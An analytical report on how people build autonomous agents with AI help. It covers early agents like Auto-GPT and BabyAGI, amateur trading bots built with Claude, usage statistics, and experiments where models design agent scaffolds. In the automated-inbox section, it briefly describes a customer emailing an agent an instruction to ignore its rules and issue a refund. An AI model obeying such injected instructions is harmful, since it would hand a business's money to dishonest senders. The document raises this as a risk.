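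Auto-GPT fits the story of the novice even less well. Richards took a degree in game development at Edinburgh Napier University, released a gravity simulator and a virtual-reality game, and then ran a business that built simulations for clients such as ecological organisations and defence contractors. AI Engineer's *Toran Bruce Richards*, a conference profile, describes him connecting models' outputs to conventional software that could keep track of objectives and act. It does not credit a model with writing that software. Auto-GPT had about 7,300 lines of code in April 2023, by Latent Space's count, compared with fewer than 150 in the first BabyAGI.

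Auto-GPT's GitHub page may have added to the confusion. Fast Company Middle East reported that the page described the program as using GPT-4 to write "its own code" and then debug and improve it. The phrase refers to code the agent can produce while it is running, but it is easy to misread as a claim about who wrote Auto-GPT.

Only BabyAGI supports the conversion claim, because it is evidence that a model's answers helped to build an agent. Auto-GPT shows what a competent programmer could build around a model through an API.

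### Popularity and performance

Interest in Auto-GPT grew quickly after Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, tweeted about it on 2 April. The next day it was the top trending project on GitHub. According to Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, it passed 100,000 stars on 21 April, more than Kubernetes or Node.js, two tools that many companies rely on. BabyAGI had about 12,000. Users can star a project with one click to bookmark it, so these figures measure curiosity rather than use.

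Kahn mentions videos of BabyAGI looking for sales prospects, and people who used Auto-GPT to research products, prepare for podcasts, or write and test software. These are mostly demonstrations that users chose to post, and none includes a success rate.

In mid-April, Mowshowitz asked what Auto-GPT had accomplished, and his first answer was "Nothing, absolutely nothing". He then acknowledged that some users found it quicker for market research than typing questions to GPT-4 themselves, but the favourable reports seemed limited to things that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing could already do. He also noticed that few people were posting results. That is weak evidence, and he conceded that most users were still setting up their tools or had better things to do than post about them. Still, the people trying these programs had been quick to share everything else about them.

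Other accounts describe the same problems. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, built an agent to do market research on waterproof shoes, but it got sidetracked into researching shoelaces. "They get confused," he told Fast Company Middle East, adding that the agents could not tell when they had already done something and were stuck in a loop. CCStartup's *Hype grows over “autonomous” AI agents that loop GPT-4 outputs* (2023) says the two programs could do "not very much" and needed a lot of human input. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* found that the general-purpose agents of the time had limited capacity for specific tasks other than making lists.

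Sequoia Capital, which had experimented with its own agents and was hopeful about them, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. GPT-4 could in principle break a job into steps, but agents often struggled to carry out their own steps. They repeated the same task without reassessing, or invented the result of a step and got stuck because little in their surroundings corrected them. They also didn't learn from earlier attempts, since users started a fresh agent each time. In the retry formula given earlier, this means that agents noticed a low share of their failed steps, so the loop repeated errors instead of repairing them.

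A person was still useful because the models were poor at checking their own work. Fall could see that a web page was half finished. A user who approved Auto-GPT's steps one at a time could stop it when it went off task. Continuous mode saved users the work of approving each step, but it also removed that check.

A year later, Nakajima was cautious. Speaking to dbt Labs, he divided agents into types by how much a person had fixed in advance. He saw companies paying for products in which people wrote out every step and used a model only within the steps. He found demonstrations of agents that planned for themselves within a narrow field promising, but none had impressed him with its reliability. He said he had not seen "anything remotely close to reliable" among general-purpose agents, the kind he had helped to make famous. By then Richards had expanded Auto-GPT into a platform on which users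 assemble workflows from ready-made blocks.

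## Have chat assistants given amateurs working trading bots?

The agents of spring 2023 did badly at open-ended jobs such as founding a company. Trading is narrower, because a bot needs only prices, a rule and a way to place orders. By September 2026, enough Americans had tried trading with AI that the Wall Street Journal covered the trend. Hannah Erin Lang's report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026), describes people "vibe-coding trading algorithms" and handing their stock portfolios to AI agents. Vibe-coding means describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it.

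Someone who has a model write a trading algorithm usually gets a stand-alone agent, while someone who hands their portfolio to a model is using a wrapper agent, in which the model chooses each trade.

Assistants can clearly help amateurs build bots that trade unattended. Whether the bots make money is much less certain, because the few published results cover short periods.

### From a question to live orders

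Suppose someone asks a chat assistant for a program that buys bitcoin when the price is trending upwards and sells when the trend turns. The assistant might suggest comparing a short-term average price with a longer one, and write something like this:

```
every hour:
    prices = the last 50 hourly prices
    fast   = average of the latest 10
    slow   = average of all 50
    if fast > slow and bitcoin == 0:  send(BUY, whole balance)
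    if fast < slow and bitcoin > 0:   send(SELL, everything)
```

The user first runs the program on past prices, which is called a *backtest*. At this stage "send" only records what each order would have cost, so the program can get through years of prices in seconds. If the result is poor, the user can ask the assistant for different averages or another rule. Next, the user often tries *paper trading*, in which the bot follows live prices but spends pretend money. The broker moomoo makes this the default for customers who connect their own agents.

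To trade with real money, the user opens an account with an exchange and creates an API key. Exchanges commonly let the owner choose which actions a key allows, such as reading balances, placing orders or withdrawing money. The user copies the key into a settings file, changes "send" to use the live exchange and leaves the program running.

Advice becomes unattended action when the user starts the program with a key that permits trading and no step that waits for approval. Until then, the assistant has only supplied text, and the user could still place every order by hand. The assistant takes no part in starting the program, and someone who read the whole conversation might not be able to tell whether the user had started live trading, because the same trading rule can run on past prices or on a live account.

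An approval step would take about one more line of code. Interactive Brokers' link to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, requires the investor to approve every trade, according to The Edge Singapore. But the link uses the same API that many of the broker's customers have used to build their own trading programs. A customer who finds the approvals tiresome could ask Claude to write such a program instead.

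### What amateurs have reported

凤凰网's *散户的外挂来了？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, describes Joel Rieger, a 50-year-old in Los Angeles who worked as a software sales executive. He spent more than a year of evenings and weekends writing an automated program to trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. He ran simulations and followed hundreds of stocks, but did little better than a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and he gave up. After Claude came out, he returned to the project and made substantial progress in about an hour.

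In 2025 Rieger connected his model to a brokerage account for its first live trades, in S&P 500 options, using a small part of his money. It lost 25%. He attributed the loss to incorrect data about volatility (how much prices swing) and to his own mistakes in training the model. He corrected the method, changed the strategy and reported a return of about 14% for 2026 up to August, which was better than the market. The strategy now manages about 5% of his portfolio.

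Rieger says that he has made up the original loss, but $10,000 that loses 25% and then gains 14% comes to only $8,550. He presumably put more money into the second version or had other gains in between. He still reads the bot's logs, checks its data and looks for bugs every day, because he finds that AI is often wrong and sounds confident whether or not it is right.

Arnold Huamanchauca, a computer security analyst in South Carolina, used Claude to build a trading dashboard and connected it to his Robinhood brokerage account. The system collects options data and places orders while he is at work. It made him about $3,000 in a month, but that is hard to judge without knowing how much he had invested. It would be a 30% return on $10,000 but only 1.5% on $200,000.

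*I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That's Terrifying* (2026), a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, describes a more elaborate system built by a computational hydrologist who had never traded anything. According to the column, the platform has 50 modules, connects to three exchanges, reads news and social media, and runs around the clock without supervision. It trades on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if some event happens. It is a wrapper agent because a language model estimates how likely each event is. The hydrologist does not say whether the platform has made or lost money.

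This case is weaker evidence about advice-only AI than it might seem. The hydrologist built the platform with Claude Code, an agent that can edit files and run programs on a user's computer, so nobody had to copy code out of a chat window. The author also says the platform was built by a person with "no relevant background", but a computational scientist with a doctorate very likely knew how to program. Rieger certainly did, and a computer security analyst probably would too.

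In all three cases the builder was comfortable with computers but was new to automated trading or had failed at it. Claude most clearly helped them build faster. The hydrologist estimates that five years earlier a similar system would have taken a start-up with a team of eight. That estimate covers only the work of building the software, so even if it is right, it doesn't show whether the trades are any good.

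The hydrologist's method for sizing bets shows how far apart those two things can be. The platform uses the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money to stake so that it grows fastest in the long run. If a contract costs *c* dollars and pays $1 when the event happens, and the bot estimates the event's probability as *p*, the share is

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

When the price is 50 cents and the estimated probability is 60%, the bot stakes 20% of its money. Even if the software works perfectly, the result depends on the estimate. The balance typically grows by about 2% per bet if the estimate is right, but shrinks by about 2% per bet if the true probability is 50%. In that case, a bot with 25 wins and 25 losses would lose 64% of its money.

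### Good backtests from bad strategies

Kris Longmore, who writes for the trading blog Robot Wealth, thinks most people who build strategies this way will lose money. *AI Will Create Millions of Quants* (Longmore, 2026) describes how a user typically prompts a model, runs a backtest and adjusts the settings until the chart of past profits looks beautiful. Much of the improvement may come from picking settings that did well by luck, even though the process feels like research.

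Suppose that 100 strategies are all worthless, and that each has a 5% chance of looking good on past prices by accident. The probability that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and on average five will. With just fourteen strategies, the probability that at least one looks good is already above 50%. Coding and testing fourteen strategies by hand could take an amateur months, but with an assistant it might take an afternoon.

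The calculation treats the strategies as independent. Small variations on one rule tend to succeed or fail together, which makes a lucky result less likely than calculated. Adjusting each rule until it fits the past makes a lucky result more likely.

A standard protection is to hold back some of the data, such as the most recent year, and use it to test only the strategies that passed on the rest. If five worthless strategies got that far, there would be a 23% chance that at least one would pass again. The protection weakens if the user tests on the same year again after every failure. It is also weaker when a language model proposes the strategies, because its training data may include text written during or after that year. When a user requests promising shares, the model could suggest companies because that text reported that they did well.

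Live trading avoids these problems, but evidence builds up slowly. A strategy would have an excellent record if its average yearly gain, beyond what safe savings would earn, were as large as the standard deviation of its yearly returns. After *T* years, its average gain would typically be √*T* standard errors above zero, so it would take about four years to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. After Rieger's seven months, such a strategy would typically be about 0.8 standard errors above zero, and after Huamanchauca's single month, about 0.3.

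Trading costs can also ruin a rule that has some merit. If a bot trades its whole balance ten times a day and pays 0.1% each time, it makes 200 trades in 20 days and keeps 0.999²⁰⁰ of its money, or about 82%. It has lost 18% to fees, and would have to gain 22% before fees to break even. The loss depends heavily on how often the bot trades:

| Whole-balance trades per day | Lost in 20 days at 0.1% a trade | Lost in 20 days at 0.02% a trade |
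|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 50 | 63% | 18% |

A person placing orders by hand would probably tire before making 50 trades a day, but a bot will keep trading for as long as its code allows. Trading shares on Robinhood still costs money, even though the broker charges no commission on them. Meredith Mazzilli explains in The Information that Robinhood sends orders to trading firms, which aim to profit partly from the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices. A backtest that uses the same price for buying and selling leaves out this cost.

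Most people who actively trade individual stocks also lose money or underperform, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026), so a bot that loses money may do no worse than its owner would have done by hand. Measuring how much assistants help would require comparing people who used one with similar people who did not, and the individual stories don't allow that comparison. Rieger's history comes closest, since he tried the same project with and without Claude, but his earlier results came from simulations and his later ones from a live account.

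Researchers have run more controlled tests on models that make the trading decisions themselves. Jerry Bell, Victor Haghani and James White of the investment firm Elm Wealth tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and Fortune (2026) calls the results mixed. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a test that connected ten leading models to live foreign exchange data. Such tests are more informative about wrapper agents than about stand-alone bots.

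Better models may not solve the problem for amateurs. The models should make fewer coding mistakes, such as the wrong data that Rieger blamed for part of his loss. But trading profits depend on seeing something other traders have missed, and those traders can use the same models. The hydrologist expects almost all trading on prediction markets to be between machines within a year, and does not expect to keep an advantage.

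### How many people do this?

Nobody seems to have a good count of trading bots that chat assistants wrote. A stand-alone bot using a broker's API looks much like any other customer's program, whoever wrote the code. The available figures mostly describe wrapper agents or people who ask for advice.

Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents in late May 2026. By early July, they had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents, equal to about 0.25% of the broker's 27.7 million customers. A Robinhood executive told The Information that customers were using these accounts largely for experiments. Some seemed to want research more than trades, and others were comparing an agent's performance with their own.

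By late September the number of agent accounts had passed 150,000, or about 0.5% of Robinhood's customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That is about 200 per account, so the total may well include both trades and requests for data.

Robinhood then offered all its customers a ready-made agent that they could instruct in plain English, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. A customer can have it check the market every morning and trade under certain conditions, or look for opportunities overnight. The agent gets a separate account, and customers can limit how much it trades and choose to make it ask before each transaction. Customers don't need to write or copy any code, so their use of the agent shows that they are willing to let AI trade, but not that anyone can build an agent from a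 model's answers.

Other brokers now offer similar products. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* counts ten such products by June 2026, up from almost none a year earlier. Some only let an agent read an account, some let it draft orders for the customer to approve, and some let it trade on its own.

Asking for advice is much more common. Particle.news' *One in 10 Retail Investors Now Use Chatbots for Stock Picks* reports on an eToro survey of 11,000 retail investors, in which 13% said they used tools such as ChatGPT to choose or adjust their holdings. They may still place every order themselves.

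Prediction markets appear to have a far higher share of bots. The hydrologist cites estimates that AI agents operate more than 30% of wallets on Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, and that 14 of its 20 most profitable accounts are bots. These estimates don't show that an amateur's bot is likely to profit there, because professionals may own the successful ones and a list of the most profitable accounts leaves out every bot that lost money. Bots that trade heavily could be just as common among the 20 biggest losers.

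### Losses and official warnings

The best-known official warning is about a different danger, sellers who promise high or guaranteed returns from AI trading algorithms. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, published the advisory *AI Won’t Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines* in January 2024. It tells customers not to believe these promises. Some sellers had claimed returns of tens of thousands of percent, or that every trade would win.

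The losses the CFTC lists came from alleged fraud. Customers lost tens of millions of dollars, and one case involved almost 30,000 bitcoins, then worth about $1.7 billion. In that case, Cornelius Steynberg, a South African, took bitcoin from at least 23,000 people through a scheme advertised as requiring no trading experience. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, published its own notice about AI and investment fraud on the same day, according to Orrick's *Securities regulators issue guidance and an RFC on AI trading scams* (2024).

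Someone who has an assistant write a bot and keeps the money in their own account avoids that kind of seller. The CFTC's more general point that AI cannot predict the future or sudden market changes still applies. They also take on risks that a buyer would not, such as bugs in code they may not fully understand. If the code passes their API key to an outside service, whoever runs the service may be able to use the account, so they could lose more money if the assistant recommends a bad service than if it writes a bad strategy.

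Alicia Vidler, a researcher with more than twenty years in automated trading, told Bloomberg that AI makes the work of hedge funds look simpler than it is. Large firms spend years refining their controls and supervise automated systems closely. Even so, a faulty system at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in less than an hour in August 2012. Vidler also warned that many trading systems are not built for violent price swings and face much greater risk in a falling market. The gains that Rieger and Huamanchauca reported have not yet been tested over a long period in such conditions.

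The law treats people who build their own bots more lightly than companies that sell them. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, explains that American law defines a broker as someone in the business of carrying out securities trades for others. A company that sells an agent may have to register, depending on how the product works. A person running a bot with their own money is trading for themselves, so that definition does not seem to cover them. Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice, and Roberts notes that it is unclear who would be liable if an agent went wrong.

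The hydrologist thinks regulators are watching the wrong people. In April 2026 a Bank of England committee concluded that the financial system had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that would threaten its stability, though it said the risk could grow quickly. The committee assessed regulated firms, whereas thousands of individuals may be running bots on a few similar models. If those models interpret an ambiguous government budget in the same way, the bots could all sell at once and cause the crisis they had predicted. The hydrologist gives no example of amateurs' bots having caused such a crisis. Irene Aldridge, founder of the research firm AbleMarkets, also worries about similar models, but she expects amateurs' bots to bring money into neglected assets and make them easier to trade.

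The column proposes that AI companies monitor and disclose how much people use their models for autonomous trading, since the companies can see the API calls. This could work for wrapper agents. But a company would see a stand-alone bot only while its model was helping to write the code, and would not know whether the user ever ran it. If the model had given thousands of users much the same rule, their bots could still make similar trades at the same time without calling the model. The hydrologist also proposes that owners register every autonomous trading system, however small, which would cover both kinds if people complied.

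## How widely are agents and automations now built by asking a model?

The method that produces a trading bot also works for routine office tasks. Someone asks a model for a program that does the task on a schedule, then lets the program run without approving each step. Nobody seems to have published a count of these programs. The companies that sell the models publish detailed usage statistics, but the categories rarely separate automations from other programming.

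### An automated inbox

Suppose the owner of a small online shop is tired of answering the same emails. She asks a chat assistant for a script that reads new messages, has a model sort them, and sends standard replies. The assistant might write something like this:

```
every 15 minutes:
    for each unread message:
        label = model("Answer REFUND, DELIVERY or OTHER", message)
        if label == REFUND:    send(refund_letter, to the customer)
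        if label == DELIVERY:  send(delivery_letter, to the customer)
        if label == OTHER:     move message to "needs a person"
        mark message as read
```

The assistant writes the code that logs in to the mailbox, the prompt that sorts the messages, a first draft of the two letters, and the setting that runs the script every fifteen minutes on the owner's computer. The owner chooses the categories, corrects the letters, supplies a mailbox password and an API key, and then switches the script on.

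Here, one model writes the program, and another, perhaps a cheaper one from a different company, reads each message while the program runs. The second model can only pick one of three words, and ordinary code does the rest. In 2024, the products Nakajima saw companies paying for were tightly scripted like this one.

Turning the script into a wrapper agent would take one more request. Instead of three labels, the model would get a list of functions, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund and writing a reply, and the program would keep calling the model until the message had been dealt with. That version could handle unusual complaints, but its mistakes would cost more. If the shop receives 200 messages a day and the model misreads 2% of them, the first script mishandles four a day, usually by sending the wrong letter, while the agent might send four customers money. A dishonest customer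 could also write an email telling the model to ignore its instructions and refund the order. The first script could at worst respond with the wrong standard letter.

A later version of BabyAGI builds small automations from a one-sentence request. The sample request in the notes for *babyagi* is to fetch the day's score from the sports site ESPN and email it to someone. The program first checks whether it already has a suitable function. If it doesn't, it splits the job into smaller functions, has a model write them, stores them for reuse and combines them. A second feature starts from a description of a person, such as a salesperson at a software company. The model makes up tasks the person might want done and the program creates functions for them, so the user doesn't have to think of the automation. Nakajima warns that both features are experimental and may not work as intended, and that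 the generated code is minimal.

### What the usage figures count

The shop's script would appear in company records in two ways. The conversation in which the owner asked for it would be recorded once, probably as programming. The running script would call a model 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year, and a classifier would probably label those calls as customer service. If one company's assistant wrote the script and another company's model sorts the mail, neither company could connect the two records. A stand-alone bot, which doesn't call a model, would leave only the record of the conversation.

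*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) has the best published figures for ChatGPT. It used language models to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and mid-2025, and 4.2% of the messages concerned computer programming. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so the same share would be about 110 million programming messages a day. If one in a thousand of those asked for an automation, users would be making 110,000 such requests a day. The true fraction could be much higher or lower, since the 4.2% covers every kind of programming.

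The sample also leaves out some of the people most likely to want an automated inbox. It covers free and paid consumer plans but not business accounts, and it excludes anyone who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of Claude's use, found that 35% of conversations on its chat site during one week in February involved computing or mathematical tasks (Anthropic, 2026). On Anthropic's API, two kinds of automated workflow at least doubled their share of traffic in three months. These were sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and automated trading and market monitoring.

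Both workflows are much like the automated inbox, so their growth is good evidence that such pipelines are spreading. It is weaker evidence about how people build them, because API records don't show whether a model, an employee or an outside contractor wrote the program that makes the calls. Anthropic reports how much each workflow's share grew but not the share itself, so either could still be rare.

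The June edition comes closest to showing people building agents. Anthropic (2026) reports that "AI agent design" is among the Claude Code topics that grow most at weekends, along with quantitative trading and gaming. Some people evidently design agents in their spare time, as Nakajima did in 2023. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, and a topic can grow a lot at weekends and still be small. In the same edition, code and technical work such as apps and scripts accounted for about a sixth of conversations in Claude's chat product and in Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic classified conversations by task for the earlier 35% figure and by what Claude produced for this one, so the difference doesn't show that programming halved after February.

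Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) sorts about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 by their main activity. This was writing new code in 25% of sessions, fixing code in 26%, and operating software, which includes running pipelines and monitoring systems, in 17%. The share for operating software grew from 14% to 21% over the period. Directing other agents or automated pipelines has its own category, but the published figure of 5% combines it with testing code.

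The share of sessions spent building agents could be higher than that 5%, because a session in which someone created a new agent would most naturally count as writing new code. The study also leaves out sessions that no person was conducting, which would include many automations. Anthropic calls these sessions a substantial share of activity.

OpenAI's figures for Codex, its own coding agent, have a similar gap. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Their classifier sorted requests under more than forty labels, none for building an agent. The shop owner's request could fall under server-side code, scheduled jobs or customer support, depending on how she phrased it. Fewer than 1% of people with individual accounts had used Codex in the latest four weeks, compared with 17.3% of those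 with accounts through an organisation.

Johnston and colleagues also measured the use of "skills", which are reusable instructions for a recurring task, sometimes with a script attached. The share of Codex users who invoked at least one in a given week rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in mid-June. People who write a skill automate part of a job mostly in plain English, so a count of programs would not include it. But the figure also covers skills that come with Codex, such as image generation, so only some of the growth comes from skills that users wrote themselves.

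The terms "automation" and "doing" in these statistics are easy to misread. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API was "automation", compared with about 50% on its chat site. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over a task with little further input, so a request to translate one document counts. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes a shift in how people use ChatGPT, especially since the launch of ChatGPT Work. "Doing" means that the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, such as an edited letter or a piece of code. Much of this work leaves every action to the user.

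### How the companies moved from text to action

OpenAI started giving ChatGPT tools before BabyAGI existed. It announced plugins five days before Nakajima shared his first agent, though only a small group of users had access at first. The main steps since then, with the dates on which the companies announced them, were:

| Date | Release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | use of other companies' services from within a chat |
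| 13 June 2023 | OpenAI function calling | a fixed format in which a model can request an action |
| 6 November 2023 | GPTs | custom versions of ChatGPT that users make by describing them |
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic computer use | control of a screen, mouse and keyboard |
| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | an agent that uses a web browser |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code | an agent that edits files and runs programs |
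| April 2025 | Codex | OpenAI's equivalent for programmers |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | browsing and running code as one agent inside ChatGPT |
| January 2026 | Cowork | Anthropic's agent for office work |

Function calling was the least visible change but probably mattered most to people building their own agents. BabyAGI's code relied on guesses about how the model's replies would be structured. With function calling, a developer gives the model a list of functions and the information each one needs. The model can then reply with a function's name and the details filled in, such as the address for a refund letter. The model still returns only text, and the developer's program still controls whether the function runs. But the company now supported parsing, which used to be a common point of failure.

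OpenAI's GPT builder, launched in November 2023, let people with no programming experience make assistants by chatting. The journalist Casey Newton tried it on launch day and describes the result in Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents*. He told the builder what he wanted, and within seconds he had a copy editor for his newsletter without writing any code. He pointed out that it wasn't really an agent, because it took no action through other services.

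Some GPTs did act. At the launch, an OpenAI employee connected one to Zapier, a service that links apps, and had it look for clashes in her calendar and send a Slack message about one of them. When Newton asked which actions OpenAI was comfortable with, Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that clear, direct actions were fine for now, but anything involving high-level planning was not. By then OpenAI had stopped limiting its own product to advice and was limiting it to simple actions instead, but the agents of 2025 made plans as well.

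With computer use, developers no longer need to write new functions for each service an agent uses. In Anthropic's method, the model receives a screenshot and replies with clicks and keystrokes. A few general functions then give it access to almost any program a person can use, although it may still use the program badly.

Companies selling a product made most of these changes, which fits the argument from competition better than the picture of a user outwitting a cautious operator. The changes also made chat assistants harder to distinguish from agents. In the second week of June 2026, according to Johnston and colleagues, 21.9% of exchanges in ChatGPT and 60.3% in Codex used at least one external tool, such as web search. ChatGPT was therefore no longer an advice-only system, even though most exchanges with it still produced only a reply. Johnston and colleagues caution that tool use is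 an imperfect measure of how far a system acts on its own, since an ordinary question can trigger a web search.

### Agents that write agents

Claude Code is the best-known agent product whose maker credits a model with writing its code. Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created it, wrote on X in December 2025 that Claude Code had written all of his contributions to the program over the previous thirty days. That describes one person's recent work, not the program's whole history. It also doesn't show how much of the effort went into deciding what to build and checking the result, which Cherny, an expert programmer, was well placed to do.

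OpenClaw, first released in November 2025 under another name, is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, built it by directing several coding agents at a time, including Codex. He told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer in January 2026 that he ships code he doesn't read. He too was a veteran developer, and had founded a software company. A model also wrote most of BabyAGI's code, but Nakajima had to move it from a chat window to his computer. Cherny and Steinberger used models that could edit files, run the program and test their own changes.

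In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. If the shop owner used Claude Code, she would probably still choose the categories and decide when the script was good enough. The agent would choose the mail library, write the files, test them on a few messages and fix whatever failed.

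The same study offers some evidence on whether people who don't program can now build such things. Anthropic calls a session a verified success if the user appears to have got what they wanted and there is firm evidence of it, such as code passing its tests. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations had verified successes 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Knowledge of the task mattered more. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. An accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly what a bookkeeping script had to check would count as an expert at that task.

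These results suggest that a coding agent removes much of the disadvantage of not being a programmer. However, the people studied had chosen to use a programming tool, and most were not building agents. Claude inferred their occupations and success from transcripts, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code.

Reviewing every step becomes impractical once agents do this much. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is far from typical. In the week that Johnston and colleagues examined, nearly 29% of Codex users at OpenAI ran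 five or more agents at once, whereas about two thirds of users with accounts through other organisations never ran two at once.

Agents also became much better at finishing whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The index doesn't specifically measure agent-building, and even the best agent fell short on more than half the projects. But the agents of spring 2023 could rarely finish an open-ended job. A user can now reasonably hand over a whole project, especially a fairly small one like automating an inbox.

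### What kind of evidence the later cases are

Claude Code can do much of the running and testing that an advice-only AI leaves to the person, so when it builds a working agent, that doesn't by itself show that advice alone would have been enough. The user also hasn't overcome any restriction, because they bought or downloaded an agent from a company that wanted to supply one. Such cases are strong evidence that people want agents, but they show less about what people would do with only an adviser.

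The two kinds of case may differ less than they appear to. The model inside a coding agent still only returns text, and its scaffold runs the commands. A patient person could type the same commands and paste the results back. A typical Claude Code session has about four prompts from the user, each followed by around ten actions, so the person would have to do about forty actions by hand, which might take an afternoon. Some prompts lead to more than a hundred actions, and few people would copy out that many reliably.

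Developers now train models on tasks in which the model acts, sees the result and tries again, and this has probably improved the code that the models write. A text-only adviser built without such training might give worse answers, even to a user willing to do all the copying. The later cases may therefore overstate what a text-only adviser of the same generation could help someone build.

Usage statistics don't cover the few months in which ChatGPT could only reply in text. The classified ChatGPT messages begin in May 2024, more than a year after OpenAI announced plugins, and the Claude Code sessions begin in October 2025. The evidence about what people built with ChatGPT during the text-only period consists of individual cases such as BabyAGI.

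## Can a model design a better agent than people do, or one that runs without it?

BabyAGI shows that a hobbyist could get a working agent loop with GPT-4's help, but nobody recorded which parts the model contributed or compared the program with one that people had written unaided. In research experiments, the researchers fix a task in advance, log what the model writes, and often score the result against human designs. They also publish failures, which people who post demonstrations rarely do. These experiments are better evidence than anecdotes of whether a model's help is enough to build an agent. They provide little evidence of whether people would choose to build one, because the researchers had already decided to.

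In almost all of them, a program or a person runs the model's code and returns the result. An adviser limited to text gets that feedback only if someone supplies it.

### Searching for a better scaffold

Most of the experiments on scaffolds use some version of this procedure:

```
archive = [a simple scaffold and its score]
repeat:
    draft = model("Write a better scaffold", archive)
    score = run the draft on practice tasks
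    add the draft, its score and any errors to the archive
at the end:
    test the best draft on tasks kept back until now
```

The search can succeed even if most of the model's drafts fail. If only 5% of drafts improve on the starting scaffold, and drafts succeed or fail independently, forty drafts have an 87% chance of including at least one improvement. An adviser limited to text could write the same forty drafts but couldn't test them, so nobody would know which one to use. When many drafts are tested, the best score may be due to luck, so researchers usually hold back some tasks for a final test.

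Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied this procedure to the scaffold that carries it out. They started with a short program, the improver, which takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks GPT-4 for better versions and returns the one that scores highest. If *I* is the improver, *u* the scoring function, *s* the code and *L* the language model, the new code is

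*s*′ = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*).

An improver's own score, *û*, is the average score of the code it produces. The researchers could therefore feed the improver its own code, with *û* as the scoring function, and use the result for the next round:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

In the main task, the code had to predict the labels of new strings of ten bits. Each label depends on whether the bits at certain hidden positions add up to an odd or even number, and some labels are wrong. With GPT-4, average scores on fresh puzzles rose over the first few rounds. The researchers then tried one improved version of the improver on five other tasks. It scored 75% on a logic problem called 3-SAT, against 21% for the original improver, but on a problem about assigning facilities to locations the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

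GPT-4 reinvented several standard search methods, such as genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate good solutions. It also proposed scaffolding techniques that researchers had published only after its training data ended. With GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, an open model, the improvers got worse from round to round, so the procedure needs a model that is already capable enough. GPT-4 itself only returned text, while the scaffold ran and scored the code. The comparison was with simple scaffolds, not the best that experts could build.

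A year later, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) compared a model's designs with several that researchers had published. GPT-4 wrote the agents, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 answered the questions inside them. The researchers gave GPT-4 a framework of fewer than 100 lines for calling the model, and an archive that started with the published designs. One of these has several copies of a model debate an answer, and another has a model criticise and revise its own work. In each round, GPT-4 described a new design, wrote the code and twice checked that it was original. A program then ran the agent on practice questions and returned any errors, which GPT-4 had up to five chances to fix.

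After thirty rounds for each subject, the scores on new questions, out of 100, were:

| Subject | Best of seven published designs | Agent that GPT-4 designed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| Mixed subjects | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 34.6 |

The gains in the last two rows are about as large as the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer the questions in those rows, which no arrangement of calls to it could fix. The search also had practice questions from each subject, while the published designs were general-purpose. That advantage alone probably does not explain the result in mathematics, because an automatic method that used practice questions only to improve the wording of prompts scored 30.6. But every test consisted of questions with a single answer. The winning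 designs combined several calls to a model, and none had to act on anything outside itself.

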